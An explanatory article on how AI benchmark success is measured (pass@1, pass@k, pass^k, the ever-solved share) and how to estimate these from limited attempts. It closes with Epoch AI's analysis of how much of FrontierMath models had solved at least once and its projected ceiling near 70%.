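# What it means that a hard benchmark problem has been solved once: one-time solution rates, reliability and saturation

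## What is counted when a problem is "solved at least once"?

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do and to compare them. The result is usually the percentage of problems a system gets right in one pass through the whole set. For hard benchmarks, evaluators sometimes also publish the percentage of problems that any system has ever solved, even if every other attempt failed. On FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, the best single pass through the main set had reached 29% by October 2025, while 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by at least one model, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025).

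### What a benchmark consists of

FrontierMath, for example, now has 295 problems in its main set. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes how a model attempts each problem. The model reasons in text, can run Python code, and, when ready, submits a short Python function that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. An attempt may use at most one million tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes, and a model that reaches 660,000 must submit in its next message.

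The meaning of "solved" depends on the problems, the grader, the budget and the scaffold. The grader decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools and a way to submit.

The grader may be a program, a second language model or a person. A program may compare the answer with a key, run a set of software tests or check a formal proof line by line. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, programs are cheap and give the same verdict every time, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form; model graders can handle free-form answers, but their verdicts vary; and human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Any of these graders can be wrong. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save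 it, even though the tests checked only one location. Faulty problems like this, with a defect in the statement, answer key or grader, cause correct work to be marked as a failure. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

A model's score depends partly on its scaffold and its token budget. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath with a limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% when Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold. The smaller limit had cut the model off on only 3% of the problems, though, so raising it probably does not explain the whole gain, some of which may be luck.

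Saying only that a model "solved" a problem therefore leaves out a good deal. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, uses "evaluation protocol" to mean the full set of procedures, from the wording of the prompts to the scoring of the outputs. Two success rates are comparable only to the extent that their protocols are.

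### Why a model can succeed once and fail the next time

An attempt is one try by one system at one problem, under a stated budget and with stated tools. (Anthropic's engineers call this a "trial".) A run is one pass through the whole benchmark, with one attempt at each problem. Two attempts by the same model at the same problem can end differently, mainly because language models generate text partly by chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.

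A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, so identical questions should produce identical answers, but often they don't. The AI company Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to the same model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked.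 After the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

A difference of one token can change the rest of an attempt, because every token becomes part of the input for the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared repeated attempts by coding agents (models that act through tools over many steps) and found that attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solution strategies. Longer tasks give attempts more places to diverge. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, one model attempted the same task three times. In one attempt it got through the stage in the first application and then stalled, and in another it never engaged with the task and scored zero.

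Some of the variation comes from outside the model. Anthropic observed on Terminal-Bench that a test computer can stop an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded if the attempt briefly exceeds the memory limit.

So it makes sense to think of a model as having a success rate on each problem, rather than as simply able or unable to solve it. The rate may be 100% on one problem, 50% on another and 1% on a third.

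### Four numbers from the same attempts

Suppose two models each attempt five problems four times. Ticks mark successes and dashes mark failures, in the order of the attempts.

| | Model A | Model B | Solved by either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ – ✓ ✓ | yes |
| Problem 2 | ✓ ✓ – ✓ | – – – ✓ | yes |
| Problem 3 | – ✓ – – | – – – – | yes |
| Problem 4 | – – – – | – ✓ – – | yes |
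| Problem 5 | – – – – | – – – – | no |
| **Score of each run** | 40%, 60%, 20%, 40% | 20%, 20%, 20%, 40% | |
| **Average of the runs (pass@1)** | 40% | 25% | |
| **pass@4** | 60% | 60% | |
| **pass^4** | 20% | 0% | |
| **Ever-solved share** | | | 80% |

The score of one run is the share of problems that the model solved on that pass. It estimates the single-attempt success rate, or pass@1, which is the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over the benchmark. The estimate can be poor, since Model A's average is 40% but an evaluator who ran it only once could have published 20% or 60%. Scores vary less between runs on a larger benchmark, but they still vary. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agents ten times each on 500 problems, an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They note that most researchers run an agent once and report the result as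 pass@1.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts by the same system solves a problem, again averaged over the benchmark. Model A solved problems 1, 2 and 3 at least once in four attempts, so its pass@4 is 60%. Pass^k, usually read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Model A solved only problem 1 on every attempt, and model B solved no problem every time. Both numbers are hard to interpret without k. Model A's four attempts at each problem form six pairs, and averaging over those pairs gives a pass@2 of 50% and a pass^2 of 30%. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

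The ever-solved share, which Epoch AI calls "pass@the-kitchen-sink", is the share of problems that any system has solved on any recorded attempt. Here it is 80%, because model B once solved problem 4, which model A never did. The figure combines both models' successes, including lucky ones, and neither model alone has a success rate of 80% by any measure.

The ever-solved share behaves differently from the other three numbers. Pass@k and pass^k describe one system and a stated number of attempts. The ever-solved share has no fixed k or list of systems, and it combines results from whatever scaffolds and budgets people used. A new model or another hundred runs of an old one can raise it, but a failure can never lower it. It falls only if someone revises the benchmark or overturns an earlier verdict. Two evaluators could report different shares for the same models on the same day because one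 had kept more old results.

In the table, the gaps between model A's pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 come entirely from problems 2 and 3, which it solves only sometimes. It always solves problem 1 and never solves problems 4 and 5, so each of these adds the same amount to all three scores. Model B has the same pass@4 as model A, but there is no problem that it always solves.

### Unsolved problems and open problems

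Problem 5 is unsolved in the narrow sense that no recorded attempt has found the answer, which its author knows. An open problem is one whose answer nobody knew when it was added to the test. Writers on benchmarks do not always distinguish the two terms. The launch text for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a separate collection of research questions, also calls its open problems "unsolved", and *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a test named Unsolved Questions, which takes its material from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. FrontierMath itself, the source of the 57% figure, consists of problems with known answers.

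Open problems have no answer key, so they need another method of grading. One method is to ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check. One problem in Epoch AI's collection is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. A computer can quickly test any candidate, but no known technique produces a polynomial that passes. Another method is to require a formal proof. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave models 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers and accepted only proofs or disproofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them.

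If no model solves a problem with a known answer, a solution still exists unless the problem is faulty. An open problem, though, may have no solution of the required form. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that very likely 10% or more, and probably under 40%, of the problems in its own collection have no such solution.

Success also means something different for open problems. Adamczewski argues that the point of testing on them is to find out whether AI can advance a research field, and for that purpose a single solution is what matters. Once a solution is public, later systems can look it up. Epoch AI therefore retires each open problem that an AI system solves and gives no percentage scores for individual systems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical statements in Lean, moves solved statements out of its current pool of open ones, and each new pool starts at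 0% by definition. A cumulative share of problems solved at least once, like FrontierMath's, makes most sense for problems with known answers.

### Three readings of a high share

Evaluators and users draw quite different conclusions when they learn that AI systems have solved most of a hard benchmark at least once.

One interpretation of a high ever-solved share is that most of the benchmark is now within reach. Epoch AI reasons that if today's models can produce the right ideas for a problem at all, tomorrow's models are more likely to solve it reliably. On this view, the ever-solved share is a kind of forecast, more concrete than a trend line through past scores. The argument assumes that the rare success is a real solution and that later training will turn rare successes into regular ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions against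 taking the second assumption for granted, because pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current system and neither predicts nor limits what the system will do after more training. Reliable solutions are therefore not guaranteed, but Epoch AI claims only that they are more likely.

People who depend on these systems tend to see this count as an exaggeration, because to them a problem solved once in twenty attempts is, for practical purposes, a problem the system fails. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) makes this complaint and treats pass@k as a measure of discovery and pass^k as a measure of dependable repetition. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes the gap between the two as the difference between "works in a demo" and "works in production". How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who can easily check every answer may be content with one good answer in twenty, but a customer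 whose booking goes wrong gets no benefit from other attempts the system might have made.

If systems have already solved most of the problems at least once, the benchmark may be nearly used up. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and evaluators can no longer reliably tell them apart. A high ever-solved share looks like an early warning of this, because few unsolved problems remain, and even fewer can be solved if some of those are faulty. But a problem that one system solved once can still separate a model that solves it every time from one that almost never does. In the table, problem 5 is the only one that no model has solved, yet model A still averages 40% per run and model B 25%.

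## How does the at-least-once rate grow with the number of attempts?

Suppose that a model solves a particular problem on 5% of its attempts. One attempt fails with probability 95%, and two in a row fail with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Twenty in a row fail with probability 0.95^20, about 36%, so the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is about 64%. In general, if the success rate on a problem is p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

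1 − (1 − p)^k

When successes are rare, the chance of at least one success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then levels off. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has about a 1% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, 10% in a hundred, 63% in a thousand, and 95% in three thousand.

### Why the average score does not fix pass@k

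Pass@k for a whole benchmark is the average of this formula over its problems. Putting the benchmark's average success rate into the formula gives the same result only if every problem is equally hard for the model. Suppose a model averages 30% per run on two benchmarks. On the first, p is 0.3 for every problem, so pass@10 is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. On the second, the model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, so pass@10 and pass@1,000 are both 30%.

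Extra attempts help only on problems that the model solves some of the time, so for a given average success rate, they help less when more of the problems are ones it always or never solves. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the shortcut of using the average success rate for every problem gives an upper limit on pass@k, and that spreading the rates further apart while keeping their average the same can only lower pass@k. This is because the curve of (1 − p)^k against p lies below the straight line between any two of its points, so averaging over unequal values of p gives a higher failure rate than the average p would. A score of 30% from single attempts is compatible with any pass@10 from 30% to 97%.

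Real benchmarks fall in between. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 short Python problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. If its success rate had been 28.8% on every problem, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. But the rate varied widely between problems. For three of the problems printed in the paper, it was 90%, 17% and 0.5%. By the formula, a hundred attempts are almost certain to solve the first two, but have only a 39% chance of solving the third.

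### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

A model's true success rate on a problem, p, is unknown, so an evaluator has to estimate pass@k from the number of attempts, n, and the number of successes, c. The obvious method is to replace p in the formula with the observed rate, c/n. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, this "plug-in" estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%.

Chen and colleagues use a different estimate. Imagine picking k of the n recorded attempts at random, without picking any of them twice. If C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, then C(n − c, k) of the possible selections contain only failures, and the estimate is

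1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In the example, there are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 attempts. Of these, 56 include only attempts from the 8 failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. The plug-in formula gives a lower figure because it effectively draws attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be counted more than once.

The second estimate is unbiased: it equals the true value on average over many repetitions of the evaluation. Any k of the recorded attempts are k independent tries, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over all possible selections does not change that. The plug-in estimate is too low on average. Suppose the true success rate is 20%, so that pass@5 is 67.2%, and many evaluators each make 10 attempts. Those who see 2 successes would get the right answer from the plug-in formula, but others would see more or fewer, and the average estimate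 across all evaluators would be only 59.4%. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even with more than five times as many attempts as k. Because the gap narrows as attempts are added, a model can seem to improve just because an evaluator tried it more often.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. When k equals n, the formula gives 100% for a problem with at least one success and 0% otherwise. For a model that solves a problem 7% of the time, ten attempts produce each result about half the time. Averaging over many problems reduces this noise, and so does making more attempts than k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on a newer type of language model, calculates the worst-case error for its benchmarks and describes two to four times k attempts as enough.

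Problems with no successes are especially easy to misread. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that the usual calculation then gives both an estimate and a margin of error of zero, although the true rate may well be above zero. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a model was given another 128 attempts at each problem it had failed 128 times out of 128, and it solved about 19.5% of them. That is not surprising for success rates around one in 500 per attempt, because a problem with that rate has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, and then a 23% chance of being solved in the next 128.

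The choice of problems also adds uncertainty. More attempts give a more precise estimate of a model's performance on the problems in the benchmark, but little information about other problems of the same kind. In a simulation in the *Hierarchical Statistical Framework*, a model made 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and averaged 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while accounting for the grouping of attempts by task gave 7.3. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey statistics, where members of one household tend to give similar answers. If the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same problem is 0.1, a hundred attempts at that problem give only about as much information about the average score as nine independent observations.

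### Results that are not independent attempts

All of this assumes that n counts separate, complete attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes coding-agent benchmarks in which n is instead the number of software tests run on a single submission. If a program passes 4 of its 10 tests, this counts as 4 successes in 10 attempts and gives a pass@5 of 97.6%. A program that passes 2 of 5 tests gets 100%, although its pass rate is also 40%. Neither program works, and the scores don't show what a second attempt would do.

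The tests are not independent because they all run on the same program, so one bug can make many of them fail. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the mistaken method gave scores of 96% to 98% where the correct one gave 0% to 12%. The simulated agents were synthetic, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about published scores. The researchers also ran a real coding agent once on each of five software-repair tasks, and it passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but completed only one task.

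Retries with feedback break the assumption in another way. An agent that reads the error message from its last attempt may have a better chance on the next one, or may keep pursuing the same bad idea. Its chance of eventually succeeding is worth measuring, but it can't be calculated from the success rate of a first attempt.

### How the curve rises

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. Pass@k, which they call "coverage", rose in nearly every case, and the weakest models often gained the most. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% to 57% on a sample of mathematics problems from MATH. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

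On many of these tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of percentage points. Brown and colleagues found that a power law usually fit the logarithm of coverage well, though it fit a few curves poorly. Under this law, when coverage is already high, the share of unsolved problems falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, so each doubling of attempts removes about the same fraction of the remaining problems.

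That is much slower than the formula for a single problem suggests, where doubling the number of attempts squares the chance that every attempt fails, so 10% becomes 1%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that each individual problem in Brown's data did follow this fast, exponential pattern. The slow pattern appears only in the average across problems, because the easy ones are solved early and those that remain are increasingly hard and need many more attempts.

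A Beta distribution shows how this works. It is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two settings, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). If the success rates across a benchmark follow it, the share of problems with rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Finding the expected failure rate after k attempts means multiplying this by (1 − p)^k and averaging, which simply replaces b with b + k. The result is

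B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

where B is the factor that makes the shares add up to one. For large k this is close to a constant times k^(−a). The setting b affects only the constant, while a, which controls how many problems have success rates near zero, determines how fast the failures disappear. With a and b both equal to 1, every success rate is equally common and the failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). With a = 0.3, near-zero rates are much more common, and it takes about ten times as many attempts to halve the number of unsolved problems.

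The table compares four imaginary benchmarks with the same average score.

| Success rates across the benchmark | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every problem | 30% | 97.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Beta distribution with a = 0.3, b = 0.7 | 30% | 61.8% | 80.7% | 90.3% |
| 50% on six problems in ten, 0% on the rest | 30% | 59.9% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 100% on three problems in ten, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

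Schaeffer and colleagues show that the success rates don't have to follow an exact Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, a power law appears if and only if the distribution of success rates p behaves like a power of p near zero. This explains an exception in tests of "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get a model to produce harmful material. The failure rate of attacks on one version of Llama 3 fell faster than any power law. The attacks had succeeded at least once on every prompt within the budget, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the decline.

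Pass@k reaches a plateau, as in the third row, when some problems have a success rate of zero. It then approaches the share of problems with a rate above zero. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually produce any answer, so "zero" usually means a rate too low for a success on any budget that someone would pay for. All eight Pythia models failed every problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, in 10,000 attempts at each. A faulty problem can also cause a plateau. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one wrong answer in the key kept Llama-3-70B-Instruct from reaching 100%.

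The plateau is specific to one model with one set of tools and settings, including temperature. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because a higher temperature makes attempts more varied and so more likely to include a correct one. Changing the model can help more than adding attempts. If an old model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a thousand more attempts have about a 10% chance of solving it, while a new model with a 20% success rate is twice as likely to do so on its first try. The pass@k formula therefore cannot describe how the share of problems ever solved grows as new models solve more of them.

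### Predicting pass@k from fewer attempts

Making thousands of attempts at every problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict pass@k for large k from its values for small k. The simplest way is to plot the early values on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through them. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object that the plotted values all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and that some are much noisier than others. They add that the straight line assumes a power law, which may hold only for large k or not at all. In their tests, extending the line often gave predicted solution rates above 100%.

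Newer methods first estimate the distribution of success rates, then calculate pass@k from it. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), an early example, used a Beta distribution to describe how likely models were to fail on different problems. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted similar distributions while allowing for success rates too low to show up in the available attempts. On artificial data with a known power law, this reduced the error in the estimated exponent about tenfold compared with fitting a line.

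Kazdan and colleagues fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They always make the next attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. This makes sense because a problem that the model solves half the time will almost certainly be solved within a thousand attempts, so measuring its success rate more precisely doesn't improve the estimate. For a simplified version of the estimate, they show that the most useful problems to sample are those with a success rate near 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 for pass@1,000. In tests against records of 10,000 attempts per problem, their method came closer to the true values than the older methods did.

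Kazdan and colleagues' prediction still depends on the success rates roughly following a Beta distribution. They acknowledge that if the rates don't, the prediction could converge to a wrong value even with unlimited attempts.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. With one attempt per problem, we can estimate only the average success rate, which is why a score of 30% leaves pass@10 anywhere between 30% and 97%. With two attempts per problem, we can also estimate the average of p², and so how spread out the rates are. With n attempts, we can estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. But pass@k depends on the average of (1 − p)^k, which expands into powers up to p^k, so when k is larger than n, some of the necessary averages are missing. Except in special cases, several values of pass@k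 then fit the data equally well. Estimating the missing averages requires more attempts per problem, since adding problems to the benchmark only makes the existing estimates more precise.

Singh and Singh used Brown's public data to measure how much this matters. They treated the success rates from 10,000 attempts as the true ones and worked out which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be compatible with the results of only 16 or 64 attempts at each problem.

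| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts | Range compatible with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

For the larger model on MATH, the highest failure rate compatible with 16 attempts is more than 2,600 times the lowest, but the share of problems solved differs by less than 8 percentage points. On CodeContests, the highest failure rate is only about 1.5 times the lowest, yet the share of problems solved could differ by 27 points. It is therefore less certain how much of CodeContests can be solved.

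The narrow ranges for 64 attempts are encouraging, but they don't include the noise from having only 100 to 150 problems. They also depend on how the success rates are distributed. On GSM8K, all the remaining failures came from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, so the hard problem was easy to separate from the rest.

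On the same data, Beta forecasts were wrong in both directions. Fitted to 64 attempts per problem, they overestimated the failures on MATH and CodeContests. For example, they predicted that the smaller Llama model would leave 8.7% of the MATH problems unsolved, when the best estimate was 6.6%. On GSM8K the prediction was 0.001% instead of about 0.21%, which missed the one hard problem almost entirely. An error of 0.2 percentage points hardly matters when estimating a score, but it matters a great deal when predicting whether any problems will be left unsolved. Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators report forecasts like these separately from directly measured pass@k values.

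Llama-3-70B never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems in Brown's data, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Its true success rate on those problems could be zero or just too small to observe. If it is zero on all of them, the model would leave 71.3% of the benchmark unsolved after 1,000 attempts. A standard adjustment for very small rates adds half a success to each problem's count, which lowers that figure to 67.8%.

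## How much of FrontierMath had been solved at least once, by models and by people?

In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI tested whether pass@k on FrontierMath rises by the same amount with every doubling of attempts, as it roughly did on many of the tasks that Brown and colleagues studied. If that pattern held, a model would eventually solve every problem. Burnham ran one model on the benchmark 32 times, then combined the results with the other runs that Epoch AI had accumulated.

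### The benchmark in 2025

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. None of the six models it tested at the time solved more than 2%. By mid-2025 the benchmark had 350 problems. The main set of 300, divided into Tiers 1 to 3, ranged from undergraduate to research level, and Tier 4 had 50 harder problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI published ten problems from the main set and two from Tier 4 as samples and kept the rest private. Burnham's study covers the 290 private problems in the main set.

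Every problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. After the initial vetting, Epoch AI had a random sample of the problems reviewed again, and about one in 20 needed correction.

Problem writers also had to make their answers hard to guess, with less than a 1% chance of getting one right without doing the mathematics. This matters more when a model has many attempts. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing would solve practically every question at least once in 32 attempts. Even a 1% chance per guess would be too high, because 32 guesses at each problem would solve about 28% of them. Burnham argues that the real chance on FrontierMath is close to zero, since most answers are large integers or complicated symbolic numbers.

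OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in the main set, while Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results. The contract required Epoch AI to get permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement publicly, which OpenAI gave only shortly before announcing its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has the text of all 290 private problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them, while Epoch AI withholds the other 53 solutions. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's side described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material, and a commenter urged them to get it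 in writing.

This matters for the October study because more than half of its runs used OpenAI models. If those models had learned the solutions in training, they should do better on the 237 problems than on the other 53. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports no statistically significant difference for OpenAI's models. That is reassuring, but 53 problems are too few to reveal a moderate advantage. The later GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, and Epoch AI found that even this gap was not statistically significant.

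### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Burnham gave GPT-5 one million tokens per attempt. He meant to use the "high" reasoning setting, but a software bug selected "medium" instead. The difference is probably small, since GPT-5 scored 27% on high and 25% on medium with a tenth of that budget. He also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI had made these runs and sent the answers to the institute for grading.

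The table gives pass@k for both systems, with the gain from each doubling in percentage points.

| Attempts per problem | GPT-5 | Gain | ChatGPT Agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | – | – |

GPT-5's gains shrank with each doubling of the number of runs. If it had kept gaining 5.4 points per doubling, it would have reached 56% after 32 runs and 100% after about 9,000. The last doubling, from 16 runs to 32, raised the number of solved problems only from 130 to 134. That small increase also supports Burnham's view of guessing, because a 1% chance per run of a lucky guess on each of the 160 remaining problems would have added about 24.

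On average, each doubling of the number of runs added about one point less than the doubling before. Burnham calculated that if this pattern continued, the next doubling would add half a point and later ones nothing. Allowing for gains to continue somewhat longer than that, he concluded that GPT-5 would probably never solve more than 50% of the problems, however many times he ran it. Another hundred attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no solutions, which fits this estimate.

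Burnham acknowledges that the data can't rule out very slow growth without any limit, or very low success rates on the unsolved problems. If a solution takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts and needs about 710 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem once. Burnham would still call such a problem "within reach", although 32 runs would almost certainly miss it.

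### All the runs together

Adding all the remaining runs in the institute's records brought the total to 127 runs, which Burnham sorted into six groups. Together, the runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, at least once.

| Group | Runs | Share solved at least once | Problems that no other group solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models from the institute's public results | 52 | 37% | 7 |
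| o4-mini (an earlier OpenAI model) | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Experiments with o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

Test conditions varied a good deal. Deep Think, a Google model that spends extra computation on each answer, was available only through an app, so four Epoch AI staff members entered the problems by hand. Epoch AI accepted eight answers in the main set that were right but not in the requested format. Without them, Deep Think would have scored about 26%, not 29%. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI used its own scaffold and, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), a limit of 128,000 tokens per answer.

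At least two groups had solved each of 140 of the 165 problems. Burnham infers that models from different developers have similar abilities, so a problem that one can solve, another probably can too. The overlap is weaker evidence for this than it would be if each group were a separate model. o4-mini had its own group but also appeared among the miscellaneous experiments, and the institute's public results included GPT-5, so some problems may count as solved by two groups when the same model solved them both times. Stronger evidence is that only one of the 134 problems GPT-5 solved in 32 runs was new to the collection.

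ChatGPT Agent was the exception, with 14 problems that no other group had solved. Without it, the ever-solved share would have been 52%. Burnham attributes this to web search, which he says no other system in the collection had. FrontierMath allows search. Its problems are private, so a model can't look up their answers, but some depend on adapting obscure results from published papers. The explanation is plausible, but Deep Think also had a search tool, provided by the Gemini app, according to Epoch AI's report on that model. In a single run, Deep Think solved two problems that no other group had. ChatGPT Agent also had a different scaffold from the others, so isolating the effect of search would require running one model with and without it.

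Tier 4 had a similar gap between single runs and combined results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in the web app with search and one on Epoch AI's usual scaffold. Each run solved six of the 48 private problems (13%). Four of those problems were the same, so together the runs solved eight (17%). Across all models, nine problems (19%) had been solved at least once. Five of GPT-5 Pro's eight were among the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI, so prior access can't explain most of its success.

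### From 57% to a ceiling of 70%

Burnham then estimated how high the share of problems solved at least once would go if someone kept rerunning all of these models. He started with the 57% already solved. Extending the pattern in the table, he projected that GPT-5 could add half a point and ChatGPT Agent 6 points, which he rounded to 7 in total, making 64%. He had no comparable data for the other models, so he assumed that together they could add as much as ChatGPT Agent, which brought the estimate to 70%.

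The sum assumes that no two systems would solve the same new problem. Their past solutions overlapped so much that the total is almost certainly too high, which is why Burnham says the true limit is probably below 70%. The allowance for the other models is a guess. Together they had solved 46% of the benchmark, but only 13 problems that neither GPT-5 nor ChatGPT Agent had solved. Burnham takes this as a sign that they have little to add, though he acknowledges that one of them might surprise him if he ran it many more times.

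Most of the uncertainty is about how the gains shrink. Burnham assumed that each doubling would add about one point less than the last, so that the gains soon reach zero. ChatGPT Agent's four gains fit another pattern equally well, in which each is about 83% of the one before. Gains shrink this way when failures decline as a power of the number of attempts, as they did in many of the experiments by Brown and colleagues. ChatGPT Agent would then gain about 20 more points, not 6, and eventually solve 69% of the benchmark by itself. The choice of pattern matters much less for GPT-5, because its gains fit Burnham's assumption better and even the slower decline would take it only to about 50%. But if ChatGPT Agent and the other models each had 20 points left, the total for all models would be about 100%, and the estimate would set no ceiling. The estimate for GPT-5 is therefore fairly solid, while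 Burnham himself calls the 70% for all models together "guesswork territory".

The estimate also applies only to the tools those models had. If web search accounts for ChatGPT Agent's 14 extra problems, giving GPT-5 search could raise its limit without any change to the model.

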